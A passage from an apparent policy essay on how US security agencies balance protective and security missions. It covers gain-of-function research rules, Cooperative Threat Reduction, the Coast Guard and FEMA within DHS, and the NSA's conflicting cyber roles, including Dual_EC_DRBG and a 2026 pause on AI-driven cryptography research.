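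The biosecurity board recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out the details. After seeing revised papers in March 2012, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared later that year. The board became involved only after the viruses existed, so it could advise on limiting the spread of information but not on whether to do the experiments.

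Later policies moved the decision to an earlier stage. In 2012 the government told agencies to review research they funded on 15 listed germs and toxins, and in 2014 it gave universities a similar duty. That summer the CDC disclosed that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. These accidents, more than any foreign threat, led the White House in October to pause new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

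NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the next five years, partly because it relied on the funding agency to identify them. The possibility that the Covid virus had come from a Chinese laboratory made this research a political issue. In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a stricter policy that combined the separate reviews for misuse and for potential pandemic germs.

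That policy never took effect. Universities had prepared for it to begin on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a germ harmful new properties, and cut off funding for such work in China and other countries of concern.

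The deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the policy on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct germ. Researchers must say in writing whether their proposals might fall under the ban. Doubtful cases go to a new review body, which should advise the funding agency within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

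Earlier policies had applied mainly to lists of known germs. The new one is based on an experiment's possible consequences, a change that Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, considers central. This lets the government restrict research on a germ that nobody had thought to list, but it also leaves scientists less certain about what they may do. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the wording would complicate the rules.

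One of these supporters, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease in general. The projects affected so far give her view some support. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, 40 of the projects that agencies paused in 2025 remain paused, and about half of those concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

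The policy reflects both fear of accidents and rivalry with other countries. It bans funding for all life science research in countries of concern, even when the experiment is harmless. It also opens by describing life science research as necessary for American "global leadership in biotechnology", much as Congress wrote technological leadership into export law in 2018. But this policy also bans some of the government's own research. Few companies make money from enhancing viruses, so that ban faced no lobby comparable to Nvidia's.

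The head of an agency can also ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the research is critical to national security and its benefits appear to exceed its risks. This does not lift the ban, but reviewers would have less time to examine the secret defensive projects that outsiders find hardest to judge. The reviewers' independence is also limited, because the funding agencies set up the review body, its members can include government officials, and the White House must approve each agency's plan for applying the policy.

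Other gaps are easier to see. The funding ban does not cover private research, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop such research. A separate federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls on Congress to extend the policy's coverage. The funding ban also allows funding for designing a germ on a computer unless a country or institution of concern takes part. The White House has promised a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, which the UK institute's AI Biosecurity Lab also studies.

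The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and the review body is operating. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The White House has fewer people to manage this work than it once did. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore its biodefense capacity.

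### Cooperative Threat Reduction

Cooperative Threat Reduction grew out of American fears about the Soviet Union's collapse. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar worried that thieves or desperate officials might sell Soviet weapons. In November, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy those weapons. The program needed the consent of the host governments because American contractors had to enter their military sites.

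The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program began its biological work with the Soviet germ weapons complex. It paid to dismantle facilities, secure collections of germs and fund peaceful research by former weapons scientists. The research grants carried a risk because they also kept the scientists in practice. According to Sell and Watson, the biological work cost about $220 million from 2001 to 2005, an average of $44 million a year. Its budget had reached $169 million by 2010, and the Pentagon requested $306 million for 2014.

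The work spread beyond the former Soviet Union as the budget grew. The House at first resisted spending outside the region, but for 2004 Congress allowed up to $50 million for short-term projects elsewhere. In 2008 it dropped the requirement that those projects be short-term. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, and in late 2014 it refused further help securing its nuclear material. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the biological program was promoting good laboratory practice and building systems to detect disease outbreaks, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It accounted for nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon program's 2016 budget request.

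This was a lasting change from destroying Soviet weapons, so it was literally mission drift, but it moved the program toward wider protection. A laboratory that can quickly identify an unusual fever is useful whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak. The results of this work are harder to count than dismantled missiles, and Congress has repeatedly asked how the program measures progress. The multitask model would predict that the program would return to work that is easier to count, but it did not.

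Hostile governments can still describe aid to foreign public health laboratories as a weapons program. In March 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing germ weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such weapons program. The accusation could sound plausible because public health laboratories, like weapons laboratories, keep samples of dangerous germs.

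The program's funding has been less secure than its purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, the whole Pentagon program received $508 million in 2012 and $283 million in 2026. That is a fall of about 60 percent after inflation. Some of the fall reflects finished work, such as the destruction of Russian missiles, but presidents of both parties have also tried to cut the biological side. The first Trump administration proposed a 38 percent cut for 2021, but Congress rejected it and provided $225 million. The Biden administration then requested only $124 million for 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*.

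The second Trump administration considered deeper cuts in 2025. Internal Pentagon memos warned that any reduction would increase the danger from spreading germs, according to *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes*, a WIRED report reprinted by Reader Supported News. An anonymous source told WIRED that a cut of more than 60 percent would cripple the program. The eventual request for 2027 was $221 million, a milder cut of 22 percent from the year before.

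Officials have also begun to describe the program differently. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs it, now presents it as part of a strategy for deterring biological weapons and describes its role as limiting "adversary access to pathogens and expertise." That is a narrower aim than building disease surveillance for a poor country. The agency was still training Indonesian military personnel in epidemiology in October 2024, so the program's future projects will show whether its work has also narrowed toward security.

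The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* presents the proposed cut as a way to match the 2026 National Defense Strategy and make allies carry more of the burden. Disease surveillance abroad does little to strengthen American forces against China. Rivalry therefore gives officials little reason to turn the program toward promotion, but it gives them other uses for the money.

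## Public-safety agencies placed in security departments, 1939 and 2002

Cooperative Threat Reduction has to compete for money inside a department whose main job is fighting wars. Agencies that inspect food, rescue sailors or help flood victims can face similar competition when a government puts them in a security department. The United States has done this twice on a large scale. President Roosevelt created the Federal Security Agency in 1939, as war approached in Europe, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Health and welfare programs mostly prospered in the Federal Security Agency, while marine safety and disaster relief fared worse in DHS.

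### The Federal Security Agency

In 1938 Congress rejected Roosevelt's plan for a department of public welfare. The following April it gave him limited power to rearrange the executive branch, and three weeks later he used that power to announce the Federal Security Agency. By 1940 the agency included the Social Security Board, the Public Health Service, the Office of Education, the national employment service and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cuéllar (2009) argues in *"Securing" the Nation* that Roosevelt wanted more control over these bureaus and more support for them in Congress.

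The move gave several bureaus more sympathetic supervisors. The Public Health Service had belonged to the Treasury, which focused mainly on government finances, and FDA officials had resented being under the Agriculture Department. The Social Security Board had been independent. All of them now answered to political appointees who shared the president's interest in health and welfare.

The agency's name helped with Congress. In the 1930s "security" usually meant pensions and unemployment benefits, but Roosevelt also used the word for national defense. In his message announcing the agency, he argued that democracies needed strong governments to survive and that Americans could be "tough as well as tender-hearted". Many conservative Democrats and Republicans had turned against his social programs but still voted for defense spending, so he had good reason to present the programs as part of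 national defense.

The agency soon had real war work. It trained workers for arms factories, kept records for the draft and tried to limit sexually transmitted disease among soldiers. A writer in the FDA's staff newsletter told food inspectors that few people could do more for the armed forces than "those who guard the entrance to the alimentary canal". Other tasks were harder to reconcile with public welfare. The agency helped to relocate Japanese Americans. It also secretly passed White House money to research on biological weapons, so the weapons program that Nixon ended in 1969 began partly under a health and welfare agency.

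Congress often cut domestic spending during the war, but the FDA kept its budget and the health and education bureaus grew. The Public Health Service had 6,200 employees and a budget of $24.7 million when it joined the Federal Security Agency in 1939. By 1953 it had 15,170 employees and $283.5 million, about six times as much after inflation. Roosevelt created the Federal Works Agency and the Federal Loan Agency in the same reorganization, but both lost funding and were eventually abolished. This comparison supports Cuéllar's argument, but not strongly, because Washington had less need for public works once the war had ended mass unemployment, whatever the agency was called.

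Under President Truman, the agency's head, Oscar Ewing, campaigned for national health insurance and called security "the best defense we have against Communism". The American Medical Association tried to link the plan to socialism. When congressional investigators criticized a European trip that seemed designed to advertise national health insurance, Ewing replied that he had gone to discuss civil defense. Congress never passed the plan, and it blocked Truman's attempt to give the agency cabinet status. Appealing to security worked better for protecting existing programs than for passing a controversial new one.

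President Eisenhower turned the agency into the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953, with little opposition. Its programs kept growing after the name dropped "security". Roosevelt had wanted a welfare department before he described one as a defense measure, so the foreign threat better explains how he justified the agency than why he created it.

### How a crisis can serve other purposes

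After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush at first opposed creating a new department. In October 2001 he set up a White House office of about fifty professionals to coordinate domestic protection. By mid-2002 he had changed his mind and proposed a department far larger than anyone else had suggested. The Department of Homeland Security took over the work of 22 agencies, from the Customs Service to an animal disease laboratory, and had nearly a quarter of a million employees.

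*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) attributes this reversal partly to Bush's wish to avoid losing a major legislative battle and partly to the chance he saw to pursue domestic goals that had little to do with terrorism.

They argue that agencies are hard to reorganize in ordinary times because industries and other interest groups have learned to work with the existing ones, and senior members of Congress guard their committees' power over those agencies. A crisis weakens this resistance because voters pay closer attention and few politicians want to be seen blocking the response.

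A president can then use the response to change unrelated policies. Openly weakening popular safety or environmental rules is risky. Anne Burford tried this as head of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan and eventually resigned under pressure. Moving a regulator into a security department attracts less opposition because it looks like part of the response to the crisis.

The new department then gives the regulator security duties without enough money for them, so the regulator has to take staff and equipment from its older duties, which Cohen and colleagues call "legacy mandates". Its new superiors expect the public to judge them on terrorism, so they have little reason to object. No one has to repeal a law to make this change, and voters may never notice it.

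Suppose a coast guard has 100 boats, with 60 on safety work and 40 on security, and the government orders it to put 30 more on security. With no new boats, the coast guard has 30 left for safety work, half as many as before. If the government pays for 20 more boats, 50 are left for safety work, still ten fewer than before. The coast guard can keep 60 boats on safety work only if its fleet grows by 30 percent.

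The evidence about Bush's motives is indirect. The White House promised that the department would cost no more than its separate parts, even though it would have added duties. It pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its aides saw security risks in the merger, and was willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues think these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older work, but they leave open how far Bush and his advisers planned that effect. A president could also have promised a budget-neutral merger to win over fiscal conservatives, or wanted a large department because he believed it would coordinate better.

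Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, describes a more passive White House. Bush showed so little interest in domestic protection that Congress could take over the issue. A month after the attacks, the White House cut an FBI request for $1.5 billion in emergency counterterrorism money to $531 million. Perrow agrees that DHS lacked money and staff and that the merger displaced agencies' older missions. But he blames this largely on Congress's attempt to control very different agencies centrally, when a White House office could have coordinated them. If either account is right, marine safety and disaster relief should have suffered.

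The theory can also explain the Federal Security Agency, since Roosevelt wanted to expand the work of the bureaus he moved into it. But if we infer from a program's growth that the president supported it, and from its decline that he didn't, no outcome could count against the theory. Roosevelt's earlier plan for a welfare department makes his aims clear, but there is no equally clear evidence of Bush's.

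### The Coast Guard before and after the move

The Coast Guard rescues sailors, inspects ships, polices fisheries and responds to oil spills. It also guards ports and intercepts smugglers. Members of both parties feared that its safety and environmental work would suffer in DHS. The House committee handling the bill voted to leave the Coast Guard out of the new department, but the White House succeeded in moving the whole agency there.

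The Coast Guard measures much of its work in resource hours, the time its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. The table combines figures from GAO's *Coast Guard* (2004) and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard’s Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012). The first column shows the yearly average for the two years before the attacks.

| Mission | Before September 11 | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2011 | Change to 2011 |
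|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | 155,969 | +709% |
| Drug interdiction | 122,694 | 69,268 | 73,401 | −40% |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | 55,934 | −32% |
| Fisheries enforcement | 91,255 | 67,576 | 93,616 | +3% |
| Navigation aids | 112,148 | 110,456 | 98,819 | −12% |
| Ice operations | 11,935 | 17,217 | 10,747 | −10% |

The hours the Coast Guard spent on rescue and fisheries work had fallen by about a quarter by 2003, but the merger can't explain much of the drop, because the Coast Guard joined DHS in March 2003, almost halfway through that fiscal year. The September 11 attacks had already forced it to patrol ports and escort ships, and it would have needed boats for that work whichever department it belonged to.

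The Coast Guard's operating budget grew by 32 percent after inflation between fiscal 2001 and 2003, and its total hours were 39 percent above their level before the attacks. Security missions took all of the additional hours and some that had previously gone to other missions. This fits the part of the theory about squeezed duties, but it shows that duties can be squeezed even when the budget is growing quickly.

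The 2002 Act also counted drug interdiction as a homeland security mission, although GAO had previously classed it as non-security work. Hours spent on drug interdiction fell more steeply than hours spent on rescue. Port patrols were displacing other law enforcement as well as safety work.

Hours are a poor guide to marine safety and environmental protection, because Coast Guard staff do most of this work on foot, inspecting ships in port and facilities on shore. GAO left both missions out of its comparison for this reason. Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, doubted this explanation because inspectors also need boats, and he cites falls of 43 percent in marine safety hours and 64 percent in environmental protection hours soon after the attacks. He also gives spending figures, which avoid the problem. Coast Guard spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001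 to less than $150 million in 2005, a drop of at least 40 percent.

The Coast Guard also issued fewer new rules. It averaged 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 in Bush's first two years, and about two in its first four years in DHS. The number had started to fall before the move, so the change of government probably explains some of the decline.

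The lost hours had less effect on safety than might be expected. GAO found that the Coast Guard saved 84 percent of mariners in distress in fiscal 2001 and 88 percent in 2003, although rescue hours had fallen by 22 percent. Officials said they had received fewer distress calls, and that boats on security patrol were sometimes already near an accident. Collisions and groundings also declined slightly. About 97 percent of the fishing crews that the Coast Guard boarded in 2003 complied with the rules, but this rate could miss violations on boats that nobody checked.

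The Coast Guard did shift toward security, but only partly, and the shift eased as time passed after the attacks. Marine safety hours rose by 40 percent between 2008 and 2011. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, environmental hours were almost ten times the previous year's. According to the House Transportation Committee (2016), the Coast Guard divided its hours almost evenly between homeland security and other missions in fiscal 2013. Total hours had fallen by 17 percent in two years, partly because ships and aircraft were wearing out, but security missions lost more hours than the others.

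### A clause to protect older duties

Section 888 of the 2002 Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, was supposed to prevent this narrowing. It requires DHS to keep the Coast Guard distinct and have its head report directly to the secretary. The Coast Guard's functions and capabilities must remain "intact and without significant reduction", and other parts of DHS cannot take over its ships or aircraft for continuing use. The secretary cannot substantially reduce any of its missions without a new law, but can waive this restriction for up to 90 days by certifying an urgent need to Congress.

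The clause protected the Coast Guard's structure better than its mix of missions. The Coast Guard kept its fleet and its own chain of command, but Congress did not define a "significant reduction" or say how many hours or dollars each mission should receive. A secretary could argue that the Coast Guard was still capable of rescuing people even if it spent fewer hours doing so. Cuéllar also argues that the Act as a whole let DHS leaders shift the agency toward security.

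Congress ordered the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to review the Coast Guard's performance every year. These reviews produced much of the evidence about the Coast Guard's older missions, but they could also make those missions appear to be doing better than they were. The review for 2011 showed hours on missions outside homeland security about 10 percent above their level before the attacks. But that total included about 64,000 hours of marine safety work, which the Coast Guard had not reported before 2005. Hours on the four missions with figures for both periods were 13 percent lower than before the attacks.

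Congress ended the annual review requirement in December 2014, and the DHS Office of Inspector General published no reviews for years after fiscal 2013. The ban on reducing missions was still law in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Preserving Coast Guard Mission Performance*, but outsiders now have less regular evidence of whether DHS obeys it.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) entered DHS without comparable protection. President Carter created it in 1979 to coordinate help after disasters, and it was independent until 2003. In DHS it had to compete with counterterrorism for attention and money. In July 2005 Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that he would move disaster preparedness to a separate directorate, leaving FEMA to concentrate on response and recovery.

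Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. Floodwalls and levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded and well over a thousand people died. Many survivors waited days for food, water and buses. FEMA had paid for a 2004 exercise that simulated a very similar storm, but officials had not finished the resulting plans. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after the storm and later told senators that natural disasters had become a stepchild of DHS. Brown had an interest in blaming the department, but others had warned beforehand that the merger would weaken FEMA.

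Some evidence suggests that the merger changed who influenced FEMA. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a study of the period between the merger and Katrina, found that states politically important to the president still received more disaster declarations. States with members on FEMA's oversight committees had received more disaster money before the merger, but no longer did afterward. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, attributes the change to the extra layers of bureaucracy above FEMA. Less political influence on spending may be an improvement, but extra layers can also slow decisions in an emergency.

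Many of the failures after Katrina had causes outside DHS. The Army Corps of Engineers had designed the floodwalls badly, and the mayor of New Orleans did not order everyone to leave until the day before the storm. Brown had little experience managing disasters before he joined FEMA. The agency had also responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and it improved after James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, took over under President Clinton. Leadership therefore explains the changes in FEMA's performance at least as well as its place in the government does.

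The Coast Guard's record supports this reply. It belonged to the same department as FEMA, but it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper report that Cuéllar cites. The merger may still have hurt FEMA, though. The Coast Guard had its own boats, helicopters and trained crews, while FEMA depended on other agencies and contractors, so confusion above FEMA did more damage. Moving FEMA's preparedness staff elsewhere would probably have made coordination even harder.

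Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed in October 2006. FEMA stayed in DHS but regained most of its preparedness work. The law made FEMA's head the president's main adviser on emergency management and required that person to have experience in the field. It also forbade the secretary to reduce FEMA's functions significantly, much as section 888 did for the Coast Guard. FEMA's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 was widely considered better, but the agency struggled again after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017.

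These protections have been weaker under a president who doubts that FEMA should exist. In 2025 President Trump suggested abolishing the agency. Its acting head, Cameron Hamilton, lost his job that May, the day after he told Congress that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's interest. In 2026, during a lapse in DHS funding, House Appropriations Committee Democrats accused the administration of depriving FEMA, the Coast Guard and other DHS agencies of resources.

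This is a partisan charge, and it fits the Coast Guard only in part. The Coast Guard received nearly $25 billion in extra funding in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, but that money is for new equipment and modernization and cannot replace the annual funding it needs for operations. The U.S. Government's 2027 budget proposal shows the department's priorities more clearly. It would use special funding from 2025 for mass deportations, the border wall and the Coast Guard's fleet, among other things. Immigration enforcement now competes with disaster relief much as counterterrorism did in 2003, although no foreign rival or attack explains the change.

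Salon (2026) reported one critic's proposal to break up DHS so that FEMA and the Coast Guard could work better and with more oversight. FEMA would no longer compete with border enforcement for a secretary's attention. But FEMA was independent when it failed after Hurricane Andrew, and it would still need the president to appoint a capable head and Congress to fund it.

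## Cyber agencies since 1981

The Department of Homeland Security also contains the main civilian agency for defending American computers, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018. The government began working on computer security much earlier, inside an intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. While the Coast Guard's missions compete for boats, the NSA's can undo each other, because American and foreign computers often run the same software.

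### A flaw reported is a flaw lost

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Windows that nobody else knows about. If the agency tells Microsoft, the company will fix the flaw for all its customers, including the foreign officials the NSA is spying on. If the agency keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to read those officials' files, but American hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

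The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. If outsiders have a 6 percent chance of finding it each year, they have about a 27 percent chance of finding it within five years. At 15 percent a year, the five-year chance is about 56 percent. The agency cannot know the true figure, and a rival who finds the flaw will probably keep it secret too. Under the multitask model, the NSA will probably keep too many flaws, because a president can read the intelligence they produce but cannot see the break-ins that a repair would have prevented.

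The best-known example of this danger involves a Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a repair. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to computers whose owners had not yet installed the repair, including many in English hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea, so a hostile government had apparently used an American tool against an ally.

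In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which security flaws to keep secret. Officials from several agencies, including the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, weigh each case together, and the NSA runs the secretariat. This arrangement is one of Biber's remedies, but outsiders can only partly check it, because the flaws the government keeps are secret.

A serious argument for keeping both missions in one agency is also that people who break into computers and codes know which defenses fail and which codes are weak. In Carrigan's terms, a separate defensive agency would have clearer priorities but might lack the information it needs.

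### The computer security center and the 1987 law

President Truman created the NSA in 1952, during the Korean War. Its defensive staff at first mainly designed and built encryption devices, but they faced a new problem as computers spread. On January 2, 1981, Deputy Defense Secretary Graham Claytor made the NSA's director responsible for evaluating computer security throughout the Defense Department. In his memo, now declassified, Claytor noted some concern about working relationships in the proposed center, but no doubt about the need for it.

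The plan was to publish standard criteria for secure computers and test commercial products against them. Manufacturers would build to the criteria, so the government could buy secure machines without paying for special designs. A report released with the memo listed both deliberate break-ins and accidental disclosures, such as a hardware fault that shows one user's data to another. The center's protective mission therefore covered accidents as well as attacks, but only those that threatened information.

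In *Computer Security Within NSA* (1983), the agency's director, Lincoln Faurer, told his staff that the center was "an integral part" of the NSA. He asked them to be as dedicated to this new mission as to gathering intelligence and protecting communications.

The NSA soon gained authority far beyond the military. In 1984 it "engineered" a directive from President Reagan, according to a memo by NSA official Clinton Brooks that the privacy group EPIC obtained and quotes in *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The directive made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removed the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, from that work.

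Congress reversed much of this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on January 8, 1988. Its stated purposes included improving the "security and privacy" of sensitive information in federal computers. The civilian bureau would write the standards for unclassified systems, with technical advice from the NSA. Cold War rivalry did not stop Congress from limiting an intelligence agency's control over civilian computer security.

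The new arrangement weakened almost immediately. In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum that set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review techniques for protecting sensitive information before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act on the issue in the meantime.

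In his GAO testimony *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) warned that the memorandum gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended. Under the Act, a president who rejected a standard had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice. The memorandum seemed to offer a way to stop a standard before it was developed, without either step. NIST replied that the group would review only proposed research in new areas. Socolar thought even this would let the NSA delay projects, though he accepted that NIST might still exercise strong control in practice.

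The NSA also still wanted to be able to read communications after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip for telephones. The NSA had designed the chip, and the government would hold its keys in reserve. Few people wanted one, and the plan failed. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain why the NSA exists, but the conflict between the agency's missions outlasted it.

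### How a weak standard became official

Encryption depends on random numbers. Someone who can predict the numbers a computer will generate can work out its secret keys without breaking the cipher. Dual_EC_DRBG generates these numbers using two fixed constants. Whoever chose the constants could have given them a secret relationship that would let anyone who knew it predict the generator's later output.

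*NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014), a presentation by a NIST cryptographer, says that NIST and the NSA wrote the standards for random number generators together and that the NSA supplied the Dual EC DRBG method. NIST published it in 2006 as one of several approved methods. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that its constants could hide a back door. NIST left the method in the standard, perhaps because users could choose a different one.

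In September 2013, news reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the back door was deliberate. NIST then advised people to stop using the method. About 70 government vendors still used it at that time, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST removed the method from its recommendations in April 2014. The NSA has not admitted planting a back door, though its former research director later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable.

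NIST asked its outside advisers to investigate, and they convened a panel of experts. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), the panel blamed weak procedures, too little expertise within NIST and too much trust in the NSA. Kelsey conceded that NIST had had many reasons to reject or change the method.

The advisers' July 2014 report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, published by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and to involve universities and companies more closely. It said NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but needed to be able to judge and reject it. The advisers could not recommend ending the relationship, because a 2002 law requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA.

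Congress had given NIST the legal duty in 1987, but most of the government's cryptographers still worked for the NSA. A protective agency that relies on an agency with conflicting interests for technical judgment can approve a dangerous product without changing its mission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a milder version of this risk after 1975, when it needed its former partner's laboratories for safety experiments.

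The weakness also endangered Americans. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

NIST chose its next major set of encryption standards more openly. In 2016 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and to try to break one another's proposals. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

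### Merging the missions, then separating them again

After the Snowden leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department, but Obama kept it in the NSA. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, announced that the agency would instead merge its defensive and intelligence directorates into a single operations directorate. He argued that both groups worked on the same networks and needed to share what they knew. Critics feared that companies would be less willing to discuss their security flaws with an agency whose defenders and spies had the same managers.

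In October 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate, led by Anne Neuberger. Three months later it reported a serious flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft and took public credit. The flaw let attackers make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company, so the NSA could probably have used it. One disclosure that the agency chose to publicize is weak evidence about how many other flaws it kept secret.

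Rivalry with Russia and China in cyberspace intensified throughout these years, during both the merger and the partial separation, so it cannot by itself explain which structure the agency adopted. Managers seem to have been trying to balance sharing information with giving defense enough attention.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

By 2026 the most important new discoveries about encryption were coming from AI companies. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US AI institute that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

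Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic's AI-powered cryptography research had been on hold since October, that Google's had almost stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements.

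On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, though officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule.

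The statement endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but it did not mention a pause. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made a similar objection to the proposed rules, telling Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

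Both of the NSA's missions could have led it to ask for a pause. A delay gives banks and governments time to replace weak encryption before anyone can attack it. But seeing a new weakness first would help the agency read foreign messages, including old ones it has recorded but could not decrypt. The December warning counts in the NSA's favor, because foreign governments can follow the same advice and protect their messages from the agency. VandeHei adds that it came sooner than even the companies had expected.

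A better test would be how long the NSA waits between learning of a weakness and telling the people who can fix it. Outsiders cannot calculate this for the 2026 discoveries because the companies are withholding the exact dates.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials have restrained leading American companies during a technological race with China, which is hard to reconcile with a general turn toward promotion. It looks more like security narrowing, since the concern is what a hostile government might do with the technology. But the reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency also blocks models for reasons unrelated to attackers.

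### Britain and Germany

Britain kept cyber defence inside an intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It combined GCHQ's defensive arm with several smaller bodies and gave companies one public office to call about an attack. Ministers put it in GCHQ so that it could use the agency's expertise and secret intelligence.

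GCHQ published its own rules for handling software flaws in 2018. Its default is to disclose a flaw, and the NCSC's head chairs the committee that oversees the decisions. In 2019 the NCSC reported a flaw in older versions of Windows that Microsoft feared could cause another WannaCry. Attackers could have used the flaw to take over computers remotely, so GCHQ gave up something valuable by reporting it.

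The two missions still mix at senior levels. In 2018 the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, and a senior GCHQ code breaker wrote an article suggesting that messaging companies could secretly add a government listener to an encrypted conversation. They saw this as a limited alternative to weakening encryption for everyone. Many cryptographers and technology companies replied that it would make users distrust their software's security, which the NCSC is supposed to strengthen.

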